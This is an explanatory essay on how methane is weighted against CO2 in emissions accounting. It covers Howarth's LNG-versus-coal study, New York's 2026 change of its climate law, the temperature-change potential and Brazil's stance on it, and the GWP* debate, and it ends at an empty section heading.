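Exporting gas by ship adds emissions, because companies must cool it to a liquid, carry it across an ocean and turn it back into gas. Howarth's 2024 study put the total for liquefied natural gas (LNG) from the United States at 160 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule of heat over 20 years, a third more than the 120 grams for coal. Burning the fuel accounts for about a third of the 160 grams, and methane that escapes before the gas reaches the liquefaction plant accounts for 38 percent. Over 100 years, LNG's total is the same as coal's for the shortest voyages and 12 percent higher for the longest.

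The study had political influence before it appeared in a journal. In January 2024 President Biden paused new approvals for LNG exports, and by Howarth's account the White House used an earlier version as evidence that emissions from LNG needed more study. The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy think tank that regards gas as an improvement on coal, attacked that version and its successor in *A Major Paper on Liquified Natural Gas Emissions Is Riddled with Errors* (2024).

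The Breakthrough Institute's most serious charge was that Howarth's 4.6 percent leakage rate assigned all the methane in the aerial survey to gas, though many of the surveyed wells also produce oil. The survey paper had warned that anyone using its figures should first divide the methane between the two. The institute calculated that this mistake inflated Howarth's estimate of LNG's 20-year footprint by 26 to 72 percent. It also found that he had swapped two digits in the distance to Shanghai, which made the longest voyage 1,500 kilometres too long.

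Howarth's published paper uses the correct distance and a leakage rate of 2.8 percent before liquefaction. The institute wanted the rate reduced further, to about 2.3 percent, because companies turn some of the gas from these wells into products other than LNG. It also thought Howarth assumed ships that were too small and delivered too little of their cargo. But it accepted that most earlier studies had used leakage rates that were too low.

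One of those earlier studies came from the US Department of Energy. Kleinberg (2024), in *Problems with Life Cycle Analyses of U.S. LNG Exports*, explains that the law requires a finding on whether exports are in the public interest, and that the department's analysis supports that finding. According to Storrow (2024), in *Is LNG dirtier than coal*, the department found in 2019 that LNG sent to Asia had a 20-year footprint 2 to 54 percent smaller than local coal's, and that in Europe the footprint was between 56 percent smaller and 1 percent larger. Using the same horizon as Howarth, the department reached nearly the opposite conclusion, in part because it assumed that only 0.7 percent of the gas leaked.

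The institute also objected that Howarth, like the 2011 paper, compared heat instead of electricity. For electricity from the same efficient coal plant and 50-percent-efficient gas plant as before, Howarth's figures make LNG about 15 percent worse than coal over 20 years but about 12 percent better over 100, so the ranking depends on the horizon. Storrow also describes a 2015 Carnegie Mellon University study that found LNG 32 percent better than coal for generating power but, in the short term, 4 percent worse for industrial heat.

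### New York's climate law

New York wrote the 20-year horizon into law in 2019 with its Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act. The act required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030 and 85 percent below it by 2050. *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026), published by Columbia Law School's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, describes three unusual accounting rules. The state measured CO2-equivalent over 20 years, which gave methane a weight of 84. It counted out-of-state emissions from producing and transporting the fuel and electricity that New York imported. It did not subtract CO2 removed by forests or other means from its emissions.

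The second rule mattered because New York imports much of its gas, including from Pennsylvania. If a Pennsylvania well leaked while supplying a New York power plant, the leak counted towards New York's total. Without that rule, the 20-year weight would have applied only to methane that escaped inside the state.

The main regulations to enforce the limits were due by January 2024, but the state never issued them. By the end of that year officials had drafted a "cap-and-invest" programme, under which companies would have to buy permits for their emissions. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul decided not to go ahead with it. Campaigners sued, and that October a court ordered the state to issue the regulations by February 2026 or ask the legislature to change the law. The state appealed, which suspended the order, and also asked the legislature to change the law.

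The legislature made the change as part of the state budget, enacted on 26 May 2026, two days before the appeal court was due to hear the case. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *New York's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*, notes that the amended law defines CO2-equivalent over 100 years and leaves out out-of-state emissions from extracting and transporting fossil fuels for New York. The state must now separately report CO2 from biogenic sources, such as burning wood. The law still bans offsetting emissions with removals and still counts emissions from imported electricity.

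The amendments also extended the deadline for the regulations to the end of 2028 and dropped the requirement that they achieve the 2030 cut. The regulations must instead aim for a 60 percent cut by 2040, as far as is "feasible and cost-effective". The 2050 target is unchanged.

Columbia Law School gives the state's emissions under the old rules and under the method for UN reports, which is close to the new rules:

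| | Old state accounting | UN method |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2023, million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 354.06 | 191.17 |
| Fall since 1990 | 14.8% | 24% |

The 2023 total is 46 percent lower under the UN method, although actual emissions are the same. The state also appears closer to its goals. Under the old rules, it would have had to cut its 2023 emissions by about 31 percent to reach the 2030 limit. The UN figures imply a 1990 level of about 252 million tonnes, and reaching 40 percent below that level would have required cutting 2023 emissions by only about 21 percent.

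The change of horizon explains only part of this drop, because the UN method also leaves out the emissions from producing imported fuels and treats biogenic CO2 differently. The UN method does not exactly match the amended law either, because New York still counts emissions from imported electricity, which the UN method assigns to the place where they occur. The new official total will therefore probably be somewhat above 191 million tonnes.

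For natural gas, Columbia Law School considers the exclusion of out-of-state emissions more important than the change of horizon. Howarth's data support this. Suppose New York imports gas for a power plant and only the last 0.32 percent of leakage occurs inside the state. Under the old rules, each megajoule of heat counts as about 121 grams of CO2-equivalent. Changing only the horizon lowers this to 87 grams, dropping only the out-of-state emissions lowers it to 60, and doing both lowers it to 57. These numbers assume leakage at the Permian rate. Gas from Pennsylvania may leak much less, in which case the exclusion would account for an even larger share of the drop.

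Governor Hochul defended the amendments as a "necessity" for balancing the state's long-term climate goals with affordability, given changes in the economy and in federal policy. The other argument for the change is that it aligns New York with most other jurisdictions, which use the 100-year weight and count only emissions within their borders. The difference in methods had made New York's totals hard to compare with theirs.

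Critics at Columbia Law School reply that the new rules make the state look closer to its targets without any reduction in emissions. They add that gas will now look cleaner when officials consider new pipelines and power plants. They also note that the alignment is incomplete, since New York kept some of its unusual rules.

The alignment argument has some merit, because two governments with the same emissions should be able to see that from their reports. But New York could have met that need by publishing a second total, as the figures above show. Cost is a reason to weaken or delay a target, and the legislature did both. It could also be a reason to change the weight, since under a cap-and-invest programme a lower weight would let companies hold fewer permits for each tonne of methane. But that is a decision about who should pay and how much, and it isn't evidence of how much warming the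 methane causes.

### Warming after the first 20 years

The main objection to a 20-year horizon is that it leaves out most of the warming from CO2. Cathles and colleagues argued in 2011 that when a country replaces coal with gas, a 20-year comparison "hides the critical fact" that CO2 lasts far longer than methane. Howarth's team had cited earlier work by Nisbet and colleagues to support the 20-year horizon. Cathles's team replied that Nisbet's team had recommended that horizon to discourage methane emissions from deforestation and burning vegetation, not for choosing between two fuels that both emit CO2.

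Suppose that a landfill in a carbon market captures one tonne of methane and, at a weight of 80, sells a power company the right to emit 80 tonnes of CO2. By the IPCC's figures, the trade is neutral over 20 years, but over 100 years the extra CO2 causes nearly three times as much forcing as the captured methane would have. The 100-year weight only postpones this problem. At a weight of 28, the trade is neutral over 100 years, but over 500 years the extra CO2 causes about 3.5 times as much forcing as the methane would have. Unlike the 80-tonne trade, however, the 28-tonne trade reduces forcing in the first decades.

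How much this matters depends partly on how much weight harm in the distant future should get, and a 20-year horizon implies a much higher discount rate than a 100-year one. It also depends on whether cuts in methane replace cuts in CO2. Howarth wants to cut both, and argues that money for LNG ships and terminals should go to replacing fossil fuels altogether. A high weight for methane does less damage under a policy like that than under a single cap with tradable permits, where companies would use it to justify burning more coal.

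Many advocates of the 20-year figure would accept having both. Howarth notes that many researchers want it "instead of or in addition to" the 100-year figure, and the Environmental Defense Fund objected only to "exclusive reliance" on 100 years. Reporting both takes little extra work if a government already records each gas separately, and it shows readers when a conclusion depends on the horizon. At 2 percent leakage, for example, gas compares favourably with coal in Howarth's data under both horizons. At 4 percent, the two horizons give different results for heat, and an official deciding whether to approve a gas boiler must still choose which one to follow. A legal cap on total emissions also needs a single weight for methane, unless the law limits methane separately. Changing that weight would also shift the burden between countries, because some emit much more methane than others.

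## The case for weighting by temperature at a chosen date

The 20-year and 100-year weights both add up the energy that a gas traps, but the Paris Agreement sets its limits in degrees, with governments agreeing to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. A government with that aim might prefer to weight each gas by its effect on temperature. Shine, Fuglestvedt and colleagues proposed such a weight, the global temperature-change potential (GTP), in *Alternatives to the Global Warming Potential for Comparing Climate Impacts of Emissions* (2005). They argued that the GTP was more relevant, because temperature is a step closer than trapped energy to the harm from climate change, and that it was still simple to use. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) likewise noted that calculating a GTP takes only short formulas and a few inputs, not a full climate model.

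### From a tonne of methane to a temperature

Like a GWP, a GTP starts from the forcing of a pulse. By the IPCC's figures, a kilogram of methane begins with about 0.21 picowatts per square metre. The GTP also needs a response function, $R(s)$, which gives the warming that remains $s$ years after a brief burst of forcing. The temperature change in year $H$ is the sum of what remains from the forcing at every earlier moment, and the GTP divides one gas's temperature change by that of the same mass of CO2:

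$$\Delta T_x(H)=\int_0^H RF_x(t)\,R(H-t)\,dt,\qquad \text{GTP}_x(H)=\frac{\Delta T_x(H)}{\Delta T_{\text{CO}_2}(H)}$$

The IPCC's current method, which *Prospective Characterization Factors for Assessing Climate Change Impacts in Life Cycle Assessments* also follows, calculates the temperature response with a two-layer model. The atmosphere and upper ocean adjust within years, while the deep ocean takes centuries.

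Round numbers show how this affects methane. Suppose that a steady forcing of one watt per square metre would eventually warm the surface by 0.52°C through a fast response, with a time constant of 4 years, and by another 0.36°C through a slow response, with a time constant of 250 years. Fifty years after its release, a billion tonnes of methane then causes a warming of

$$2.49\left[0.52\,\frac{e^{-50/11.8}-e^{-50/4}}{11.8-4}+0.36\,\frac{e^{-50/250}-e^{-50/11.8}}{250-11.8}\right]\approx 0.0054\text{°C}$$

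Here 2.49 is methane's summed forcing over 100 years and 11.8 is its lifetime. The ratio's CO2 term comes from *Updated Global Warming Potentials and Radiative Efficiencies of Halocarbons*, which uses a model with the same overall sensitivity of 0.88°C per watt. In that model, a billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.00046°C of warming in year 50, so methane's weight is about 12.

| Years after release | Warming from a billion tonnes of methane | Warming from a billion tonnes of CO2 | Methane's weight |
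|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.032°C | 0.00054°C | 59 |
| 50 | 0.0054°C | 0.00046°C | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0026°C | 0.00041°C | 6 |

The last two weights lie between the IPCC's values for non-fossil and fossil methane. Between year 20 and year 100, the warming from methane falls by 92 percent and the warming from CO2 by 23 percent. GWP100 includes the strong forcing of methane's first decades, whereas almost all the methane warming included in GTP100 comes from the slow response of the deep ocean.

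The gap between 28 and 6 arises mainly because the GTP counts the temperature change in a single year, not because it measures temperature. Shine and colleagues proposed two versions of the GTP. One compares single pulses, as above, and the other compares lasting changes in emissions. Over horizons of more than about 100 years, the version for lasting changes gave nearly the same weights as the GWP. Moosmann and Herold describe a later variant, the integrated GTP, which adds up the temperature change over a whole period and also comes out close to the GWP in most cases.

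The 2005 paper also tested both versions against a more detailed climate model. The pulse version did poorly except for long-lived gases, while the version for lasting changes did well for gases with a wide range of lifetimes. Researchers have still mostly used the pulse version since then, with better response functions.

### When the date stays fixed

GTP100 weights methane released in 2060 by its effect on temperature in 2160, which is of little use to a government that wants warming to peak this century. Moosmann and Herold make this objection and note that researchers at a 2014 UN session recommended a horizon of 40 to 60 years for the 2°C limit.

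Another version, the dynamic GTP, keeps the target year fixed and lets the horizon shrink. At the 2023 workshop on metrics, IPCC experts gave the hypothetical example of a world in which the temperature peaks in 2070. Emissions in 2030 would get a 40-year GTP, emissions in 2040 a 30-year GTP and emissions in 2050 a 20-year GTP. The simple model above, with CO2's warming interpolated between the dates in the table, gives these weights:

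| Year of emission | Years until the 2070 peak | Methane's weight | GWP100, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40 | 18 | 28 |
| 2040 | 30 | 31 | 28 |
| 2050 | 20 | 59 | 28 |

The weight goes on rising towards about 118, the ratio of the two gases' forcing at the moment of release.

The argument for raising methane's weight over time is that it makes a temperature limit cheaper to meet. Most of the warming from methane released in 2030 will have faded by 2070, so cutting that methane does little to lower the peak, while a tonne of CO2 released in 2030 adds almost as much to the peak as one released in 2050. A government should therefore pay more for CO2 cuts at first and raise the price of methane later. A metric with a fixed horizon doesn't support this approach, because it gives methane the same weight however close the target is.

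However, according to UNFCCC's account of the workshop, the IPCC experts said the dynamic GTP could lower the global cost of limiting warming by only a few percent compared with GWP100. Even that depends on companies foreseeing changes in the weight and being able to respond to them. The saving is small because the two weights are similar over the next few decades, and because much methane is cheap to cut while some, especially from farming, would remain even at a very high price. The exact weight affects cuts only to the methane in between.

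For the 1.5°C limit, the target-year version gives methane a higher weight than GWP100 does. The experts said in 2023 that warming on such a path would peak around 2050, which was then 27 years away. In the simple model, methane's weight was about 38 in 2023 and is about 46 in 2026. Both are above the official weight of 28, whereas GTP100, despite its similar name, gives a weight of only 6.

### Objections and replies

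The GTP is more uncertain than the GWP because it takes the extra step from forcing to temperature. Methane's warming in year 100 depends almost entirely on the slow response of the deep ocean, while CO2's depends mostly on the fast response, so errors in the two do not cancel in the ratio. Supporters of the GTP reply that this uncertainty comes from the climate itself. The GWP avoids it by stopping at forcing, but a smaller margin of error on forcing does not make anyone's estimate of temperature more accurate. This reply works for a government that cares about temperature, but it helps less in a carbon market, where traders need a weight that will not change sharply when scientists revise their understanding of the deep ocean.

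A more serious problem is that the GTP leaves out warming in every year except the chosen one. Suppose a company emits a tonne of methane and, under GTP100, offsets it by removing 6 tonnes of CO2. The two effects cancel in year 100, but in year 20 the methane warms the planet almost ten times as much as the removal cools it. The target-year version misses warming after the chosen date. If a company cuts a tonne of methane in 2050 and sells the right to emit 59 tonnes of CO2, the trade is neutral in 2070, but by 2150 the CO2 causes almost ten times the warming that the methane would have.

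A supporter can answer the objection about the years before the chosen date. If the temperature is still rising towards its peak, every earlier year is cooler, so a policy that keeps warming within the limit at the peak also does so before it. But people and ecosystems suffer from warming in every year, and from the speed of warming. For this reason the IPCC experts said that the GTP does not fit an approach that weighs the cost of cuts against the damage they avoid. A government that wants the limit to hold after 2070 must also add another rule, because the 2070 weight contains no information about later years.

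A GTP also depends even more on its date than a GWP does on its horizon. Supporters of the target-year version have a good reply, which is that the date follows from the temperature limit and is not a free choice. But somebody still has to forecast when the peak will come, and the forecast depends on how fast countries cut their emissions. Suppose officials expect a peak in 2050 and give methane released in 2030 a weight of 59. If countries cut CO2 too slowly and the expected peak slips to 2070, the weight falls to 18. Failure to cut CO2 fast enough would then weaken the incentive to cut methane. This is a practical worry because current pledges do not match a path to 1.5°C. Moosmann and Herold add that even a planned rise in the weight would make long-term strategies hard to design.

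### The combined GTP

The IPCC's 2021 report includes another version, the combined GTP (CGTP), which depends much less on the chosen date. It compares a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions with a single release of CO2. The CGTP is the warming in year $H$ from emitting an extra tonne of methane every year until then, divided by the warming from one tonne of CO2 released at the start.

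In the simple model, emitting an extra tonne of methane every year has the same effect on temperature as a one-time emission of about 3,100 tonnes of CO2 after 50 years, and about 3,800 tonnes after 100. The weight rises by less than a quarter because the warming from a steady flow of methane soon nearly levels off, whereas the pulse GTP halves over the same interval. A farmer who permanently cuts methane by 10 tonnes a year has about the same effect on the temperature 50 years later as someone who removes 31,000 tonnes of CO2 once.

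A country that reached net zero under this metric would roughly stop adding to warming, so the CGTP is good for describing the temperature effect of a long-term plan but is a poor exchange rate for yearly accounts. Moosmann and Herold point out that officials usually compare measures to cut methane with measures to cut CO2 over one or a few years, which the CGTP does not do directly. It also credits the farmer with 31,000 tonnes for a promise to keep the herd smaller indefinitely. If a later owner enlarges the herd again, the CO2 that somebody emitted against that credit stays in the air. GWP* uses the same physical idea in a form that countries could apply every year.

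### Brazil's support for the GTP

Brazil's government has long argued for the GTP. Its main reason, which also motivated the metric, is that the UN climate convention is about limiting warming, so countries should measure their gases by their effect on temperature. Other supporters add that GWP100 overstates methane's contribution and understates CO2's.

Brazil has also used the GTP alongside the GWP in its reports to the UN. In *Influência da adoção de diferentes métricas e horizontes temporais*, a policy brief from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, Oliveira Fiorini, Bakman and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of metric changes the figures for farming. Brazilian agriculture's emissions in 2020 were 554 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent under GWP100, or 31 percent of the national total, but 198 million tonnes under GTP100, or 15 percent.

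Brazil has asked other governments to consider weighting gases by temperature at a chosen date, but its own pledges use GWP100. Its 2015 pledge promised to cut emissions 37 percent below the 2005 level by 2025 and 43 percent by 2030, and government slides on the pledge give GWP100 as the metric. Its pledge for 2035 limits emissions to between 0.85 and 1.05 billion tonnes, also in GWP terms, according to Instituto Talanoa's *Brazil's new NDC is paved by strong climate policies* (2024).

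Brazil has an interest in a low weight for methane. According to O Popular's *Emissões de metano no Brasil cresceram 6% em três anos*, Brazil emitted 20.8 million tonnes of methane in 2023, of which 15.7 million came from agriculture, mostly from the digestion of cattle. That agricultural methane counts as about 440 million tonnes of CO2 at a weight of 28 and about 71 million at the GTP100 value of 4.5. Moosmann and Herold ask that anyone who departs from GWP100 state which countries and industries gain from the change. They do not name Brazil, but its cattle producers would gain from a change to GTP100.

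But Brazilian beef would still count as a source of emissions under the GTP. SEEG (2026), a set of emissions estimates by a network of Brazilian environmental groups, attributes 51 percent of the country's gross emissions to cattle and other livestock, a figure that appears to include deforestation for pasture. Clearing forest releases mainly CO2, which has a weight of 1 under every metric. Because methane would have less weight, deforestation would make up a larger share of the total.

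Oliveira Fiorini and colleagues oppose the GTP because it would hurt Brazilian farming. Brazil's plan for low-carbon agriculture includes turning manure into biogas, which prevents methane emissions. Once a national carbon market and international trade in emission cuts begin, a project that prevents a tonne of methane could claim 28.6 tonnes of CO2-equivalent under their GWP100 value but only 4.5 under GTP100. They therefore urge the government to abandon its preference for the GTP and report the results of farm and land-use measures in GWP100. A low methane weight benefits ranchers who expect to go on emitting but reduces what others can earn by selling methane cuts.

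Brazil's argument can be sound even though Brazil has an interest in it, but it supports GTP100 only weakly. If countries should measure gases by their effect on the Paris temperature limits, the horizon should end when warming is due to peak. Methane's weight would then be well above 6 and would rise as the peak approached. GTP100 would suit a goal for the temperature a century after each emission, but governments have not set one.

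In March 2024, Group SUR, a negotiating group that includes Brazil and Argentina, asked for the UN's next research dialogue to discuss how the choice of metric affects climate policy, but it did not name a preferred metric (Group SUR, 2024). Brazil submitted its first transparency report under the Paris Agreement that December, and experts reviewed it in May 2025, according to the Government of Brazil's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP)* (2026). Countries can still use the GTP in such reports only as a supplement to GWP100. Brazil's next formal chance to change that is in June 2027, when the UN talks on metrics resume.

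## The case for counting changes in methane emissions

GWP*, which mainly counts changes in methane emissions, turns the idea behind the combined GTP into a figure that countries could calculate every year. Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and colleagues published the idea in 2016. *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants* (Allen, Shine and colleagues, 2018) named the method and described it more fully.

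The case starts from a fault in GWP100 totals that appears when methane emissions fall. In the four most ambitious scenarios examined, the running total grows by almost 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent after the temperature has largely stopped rising. The same amount of CO2 would have added nearly half a degree of warming. Switching to another fixed weight, such as GWP20 or a GTP, doesn't fix this because it only makes the methane part of the total larger or smaller. Even a GTP that changes with the date still counts methane emissions as additional CO2 when they are falling.

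### From a change in rate to an amount of CO2

As with the combined GTP, a farmer who starts a herd that emits one tonne of methane a year has about the same effect on temperature as someone who releases a certain amount of CO2 once. To find that amount, Allen and colleagues use the ordinary GWP100. At a weight of 28, the herd emits 2,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent over a century. GWP100 counts this evenly, at 28 tonnes a year. GWP* counts all of it in the herd's first 20 years, at 140 tonnes a year, and then nothing for as long as the herd's emissions stay the same:

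$$E_{\text{we}}(t)=28\times 100\times\frac{E(t)-E(t-20)}{20}=140\,\big[E(t)-E(t-20)\big]$$

Here $E(t)$ is the methane emitted in year $t$, and $E_{\text{we}}(t)$ is the "CO2-warming-equivalent", the amount of CO2 that would have about the same effect on temperature. If the farmer sells the herd, the formula subtracts 140 tonnes a year for 20 years.

The 20-year comparison smooths the yearly figures. A shorter gap would make them jump more when emissions changed, without altering the long-run total. The comparison also delays the count by ten years on average, which is appropriate because temperature takes at least a decade longer to respond to a lasting change in methane emissions than to a release of CO2.

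Allen and colleagues also say that the time horizon hardly matters as long as it is much longer than methane's lifetime, because the GWP falls as the horizon lengthens but is multiplied by more years. The IPCC's 2021 figures support this only roughly. Lengthening the horizon from 100 to 500 years lowers methane's GWP by 71 percent but raises the product of the GWP and the horizon by 43 percent.

The 2018 formula counts steady methane emissions as zero, and so misses the slow warming that they go on causing. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, therefore added a second term:

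$$E_{\text{we}}(t)=28\left[0.75\times100\times\frac{E(t)-E(t-20)}{20}+0.25\times E(t)\right]$$

The first term represents the fast response of the atmosphere and upper ocean, and the second represents the slow response of the deep ocean. Cain and colleagues used a simple climate model to calculate methane's warming from 1900 to 2100, then found the shares of the two terms that best matched it. The first term's share was 0.68, 0.80 and 0.77 in three emission scenarios, and they used the average. They made the shares add up to one so that a steady new source would count for as much over its first century as it does under GWP100.

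With these shares, the formula gives zero when methane emissions fall by about 0.3 percent a year, but that rate is uncertain. When Cain and colleagues varied the climate model's settings, the decline needed to hold the temperature steady ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 percent a year.

Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, replaced the fit to modelled temperatures with a direct derivation. They looked for the CO2 emissions that would produce the same forcing as a given flow of methane. If CO2 emissions stopped, their forcing would fade by about 0.33 percent a year over the following decades. To copy methane's forcing, CO2 emissions must therefore supply any increase in forcing and also make up for this fading:

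$$\alpha\,E_{\text{we}}(t)=\frac{dF(t)}{dt}+\rho F(t)$$

In this equation $F$ is methane's forcing, $\rho$ is the fading rate of 0.0033 a year, and $\alpha$ is the forcing that a tonne of CO2 adds. The solution has the same two terms as the 2019 formula, multiplied by 1.13. The extra 13 percent arises because GWP* counts most of the CO2 early in the century, where it has longer to fade. Smith and colleagues' final form is

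$$E_{\text{we}}(t)=\text{GWP}_{100}\times\big[4.53\,E(t)-4.25\,E(t-20)\big]$$

or, with a weight of 28 and some rounding, 128 times this year's methane minus 120 times the methane of 20 years ago. The three versions treat a new source of one tonne a year as follows, in tonnes of CO2:

| Version | Each year for the first 20 years | Each year after that | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 140 | 0 | 2,800 |
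| 2019 | 112 | 7 | 2,800 |
| 2021 | 128 | 8 | 3,200 |
| GWP100, for comparison | 28 | 28 | 2,800 |

*Are single global warming potential impact assessments adequate for carbon footprints* explains the two numbers in the 2021 version. The 128 stands for the strong early effect of a tonne of methane, and the 120 for the part of that effect that disappears as the methane breaks down.

An emitter's history therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that a farm emits 100 tonnes of methane this year. GWP100 counts this as 2,800 tonnes of CO2 whatever happened before, but the 2021 version of GWP* gives very different results:

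| The farm's methane 20 years ago | This year's total under GWP* |
|---|---|
| None | 12,800 |
| 83 tonnes | about 2,800 |
| 100 tonnes | 800 |
| 107 tonnes | about 0 |
| 130 tonnes | −2,800 |

These figures agree with the IPCC's assessment of GWP100. In *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Dwyer (2025) quotes the IPCC as finding that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of 3 to 4 (3.5 in the table) and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the first 20 years (4.6 in the table).

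### How well the totals track temperature

Warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted. If GWP* converts methane into an equivalent amount of CO2, the running total of methane emissions under GWP* should be roughly proportional to the warming from methane in the same way. The IPCC tested this in its 2021 report with two scenarios, one with strong climate policy and one with much weaker policy. It added up methane emissions from 1750 to 2100 under several metrics, multiplied each running total by the warming that a tonne of CO2 causes, and compared the results with the temperature from a simple climate model.

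According to Collins and Frame, GWP100 and GWP* both follow the modelled warming while methane emissions rise, but only GWP* still follows it once emissions begin to fall. Rice (2025), in *A "controversial" methane metric?*, notes that GWP20 overestimates the warming almost throughout. This is expected, since GWP20 gives each tonne nearly three times the weight that GWP100 does, and GWP100 is already about right while emissions are rising. Running totals based on GWP20 are therefore a poor guide to temperature, whatever its merits as an incentive.

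Allen and colleagues also tested the metrics by region. They modelled how much each region's emissions had warmed the planet by 2012 and compared this with the region's cumulative emissions of all gases. The typical error was 2 percent with GWP* and 9 percent with GWP100. The gap is modest because CO2 makes up most of many regions' past emissions. For the current rate of warming, where recent changes in methane matter more, the errors were 9 percent with GWP* and over 30 percent with GWP100.

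All these comparisons use simple climate models, and Cain and colleagues tested their formula on the same kind of model output they had fitted it to. Smith and colleagues' derivation is a useful check because it doesn't rely on modelled temperatures. But their extra 13 percent improved the match only in scenarios with deep emission cuts and worsened it in scenarios with higher emissions. They concluded that the 2019 version's good match in the higher-emission scenarios was a coincidence, and accepted that a correction of about 10 percent might not be worth the added complexity.

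These problems are small compared with GWP100's errors when emissions fall. Even critics of GWP* accept that it describes temperature well. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who has criticised how countries might apply GWP*, told Dwyer that "the debate is on the application".

### "A model, not a metric"

The most direct attack on that application is _GWP* is a model, not a metric_, by the climate modellers Meinshausen and Nicholls (2022). They call GWP* an "excellent model" for converting a series of emissions into a temperature. But governments and carbon markets need a metric that measures the effect of emitting one more tonne. They also need yearly totals that show whether they are on course, in a form that non-specialists can use and that fits existing targets. Meinshausen and Nicholls argue that GWP* can put gases on a common scale but meets none of these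 needs.

Their main example is that GWP* can give a result with the wrong sign. The farm that emitted 130 tonnes of methane 20 years ago and emits 100 tonnes now gets a total of minus 2,800 tonnes, as if it were removing CO2 from the air. Yet this year's 100 tonnes make the planet warmer than it would be without them. Cain and colleagues argue instead that GWP100 has the wrong sign, because it counts the farm's methane as adding to warming while the farm's contribution to the temperature is falling.

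Both charges are correct, because the two sides are measuring different things. Meinshausen and Nicholls want to measure the effect of this year's methane, while GWP* measures the change in temperature from all the methane the farm has ever emitted, including the declining effect of what it emitted 20 years ago. Under GWP*, an extra tonne adds 128 tonnes to this year's total and takes 120 off the total 20 years later, so the farm gains nothing by emitting it.

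A carbon market could in principle work this way, but with odd results. For each tonne of new methane, a farmer would pay for 128 tonnes of CO2 now and get a refund for 120 tonnes in 20 years. With a constant permit price and 3 percent interest, the refund is worth about 66 tonnes today, so the farmer would in effect pay for 62 tonnes, more than twice the official weight. The farm would also receive a free allowance each year for 120 times its methane emissions of 20 years ago. Using GWP* would therefore penalize new methane and favor long-established emitters. A new farm next door that also emitted 100 tonnes of methane would owe 12,800 tonnes of CO2, while the older farm earned 2,800. Meinshausen and Nicholls object that a metric should treat the same emission alike wherever it occurs, and that policymakers should decide who deserves a larger allowance. Between countries, this becomes a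 dispute about fairness.

They also argue that GWP* totals fluctuate too much to be used in law. Under the 2018 version, New Zealand's reported total greenhouse gas emissions would have fallen by 38 percent between 1986 and 1989, and under the 2021 version by 29 percent. Under GWP100, they rose by 1.5 percent. From 1990 to 2018, GWP* and GWP100 gave New Zealand almost the same trend.

The swings come from subtracting one large number from another. Suppose a country has emitted a million tonnes of methane every year for decades, which GWP* counts as 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If its methane emissions dip by 1 percent for a single year, the GWP100 figure also falls by 1 percent, but the GWP* figure falls by 16 percent. Twenty years later, the GWP* figure rises by 15 percent because of that dip, even though emissions that year are at their usual level. A country could therefore miss a target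 because a drought had reduced its herd two decades earlier.

Running totals are much steadier because, in the 2018 version, they depend on a country's average methane emissions over the past 20 years, which one unusual year hardly changes. Allen and colleagues proposed that countries state their pledges as totals over time. This would largely solve the problem for a budget covering several decades, but not for a carbon market that settles every year or a five-year target.

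Switching to GWP* would also require governments to renegotiate their pledges, because for many countries the change in emissions between 1990 and 2018 differs by 50 or even 100 percent or more between the two methods. Meinshausen and Nicholls add that net zero under GWP* would only hold the temperature at its peak, while net zero under GWP100 would lower it slowly. In their slides, Collins and Frame answer that governments that wanted cooling could set a target below zero. About minus 5.5 billion tonnes a year would lower the temperature by a quarter of a degree per century. That would make the rate of cooling an explicit choice, whereas under GWP100 it depends on how much methane remains. But governments would have to agree on a target that sounds harder than their current one.

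### What its authors say it is for

Allen now makes modest claims for GWP*. He told Dwyer that it is a "handy way of calculating the warming impact of activities. Nothing more", and that people could forget about it and use a climate model instead. This comes close to accepting the claim in Meinshausen and Nicholls's title, that GWP* is a model, not a metric. "Demonstrating GWP*" (Lynch, Cain and colleagues, 2020) had already described the method as producing similar warming "without requiring a like-for-like weighting per emission", but a carbon market needs such a weighting.

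The early papers were more ambitious. Allen and colleagues wanted countries to write their climate pledges in GWP* terms. Cain and colleagues suggested using GWP* in the global stocktake and said it would keep the gases interchangeable. So Meinshausen and Nicholls were criticising a real proposal, even if its proponents have since put more weight on description than on targets.

The researchers who developed GWP* warned against some uses of it from the start. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that constant high methane emissions may count as zero and still be an important cause of past warming, and a good opportunity to reduce it. Cain and colleagues said their results were not simply an argument for giving methane a lower weight than GWP100 does, because most climate policies involve larger changes in emissions than the slow decline that GWP* counts as zero. They added that their formula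 might need different shares for other short-lived gases.

In 2019 Cain wrote that New Zealand could declare itself climate-neutral almost immediately because its farmers were reducing methane. Meinshausen and Nicholls quote this as a sign that some supporters see no need to cut CO2. But in the next sentence, which Dwyer includes, Cain calls this "a free pass to all the other sectors, courtesy of New Zealand's farmers", which reads more like a warning.

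Allen rejects the charge that GWP* itself gives anyone a free pass, arguing that "no metric tells you what to do". He compares a livestock industry whose methane emissions fall by 3 percent a decade with a country that grew rich on fossil fuels and then cut its CO2 emissions to zero. Both have caused a lot of warming but no longer add to it, and people readily call the country climate-neutral. The comparison holds for temperature, but it leaves out that the livestock industry could reverse much of its past warming within decades by emitting less, while the country would have to pay to take CO2 out of the air. Allen does say that livestock farming is "unsustainable globally" and needs to start shrinking.

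Rogelj's view seems the most useful for policy. He thinks GWP* could work if governments designed their targets around it from the start, with safeguards against unfair results, but that they cannot simply apply it to targets set with GWP100 in mind. As of October 2025, no country used GWP* in its official emission reports or targets, though some had considered targets based on the same idea of no additional warming.

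### Companies and the "shadow company"

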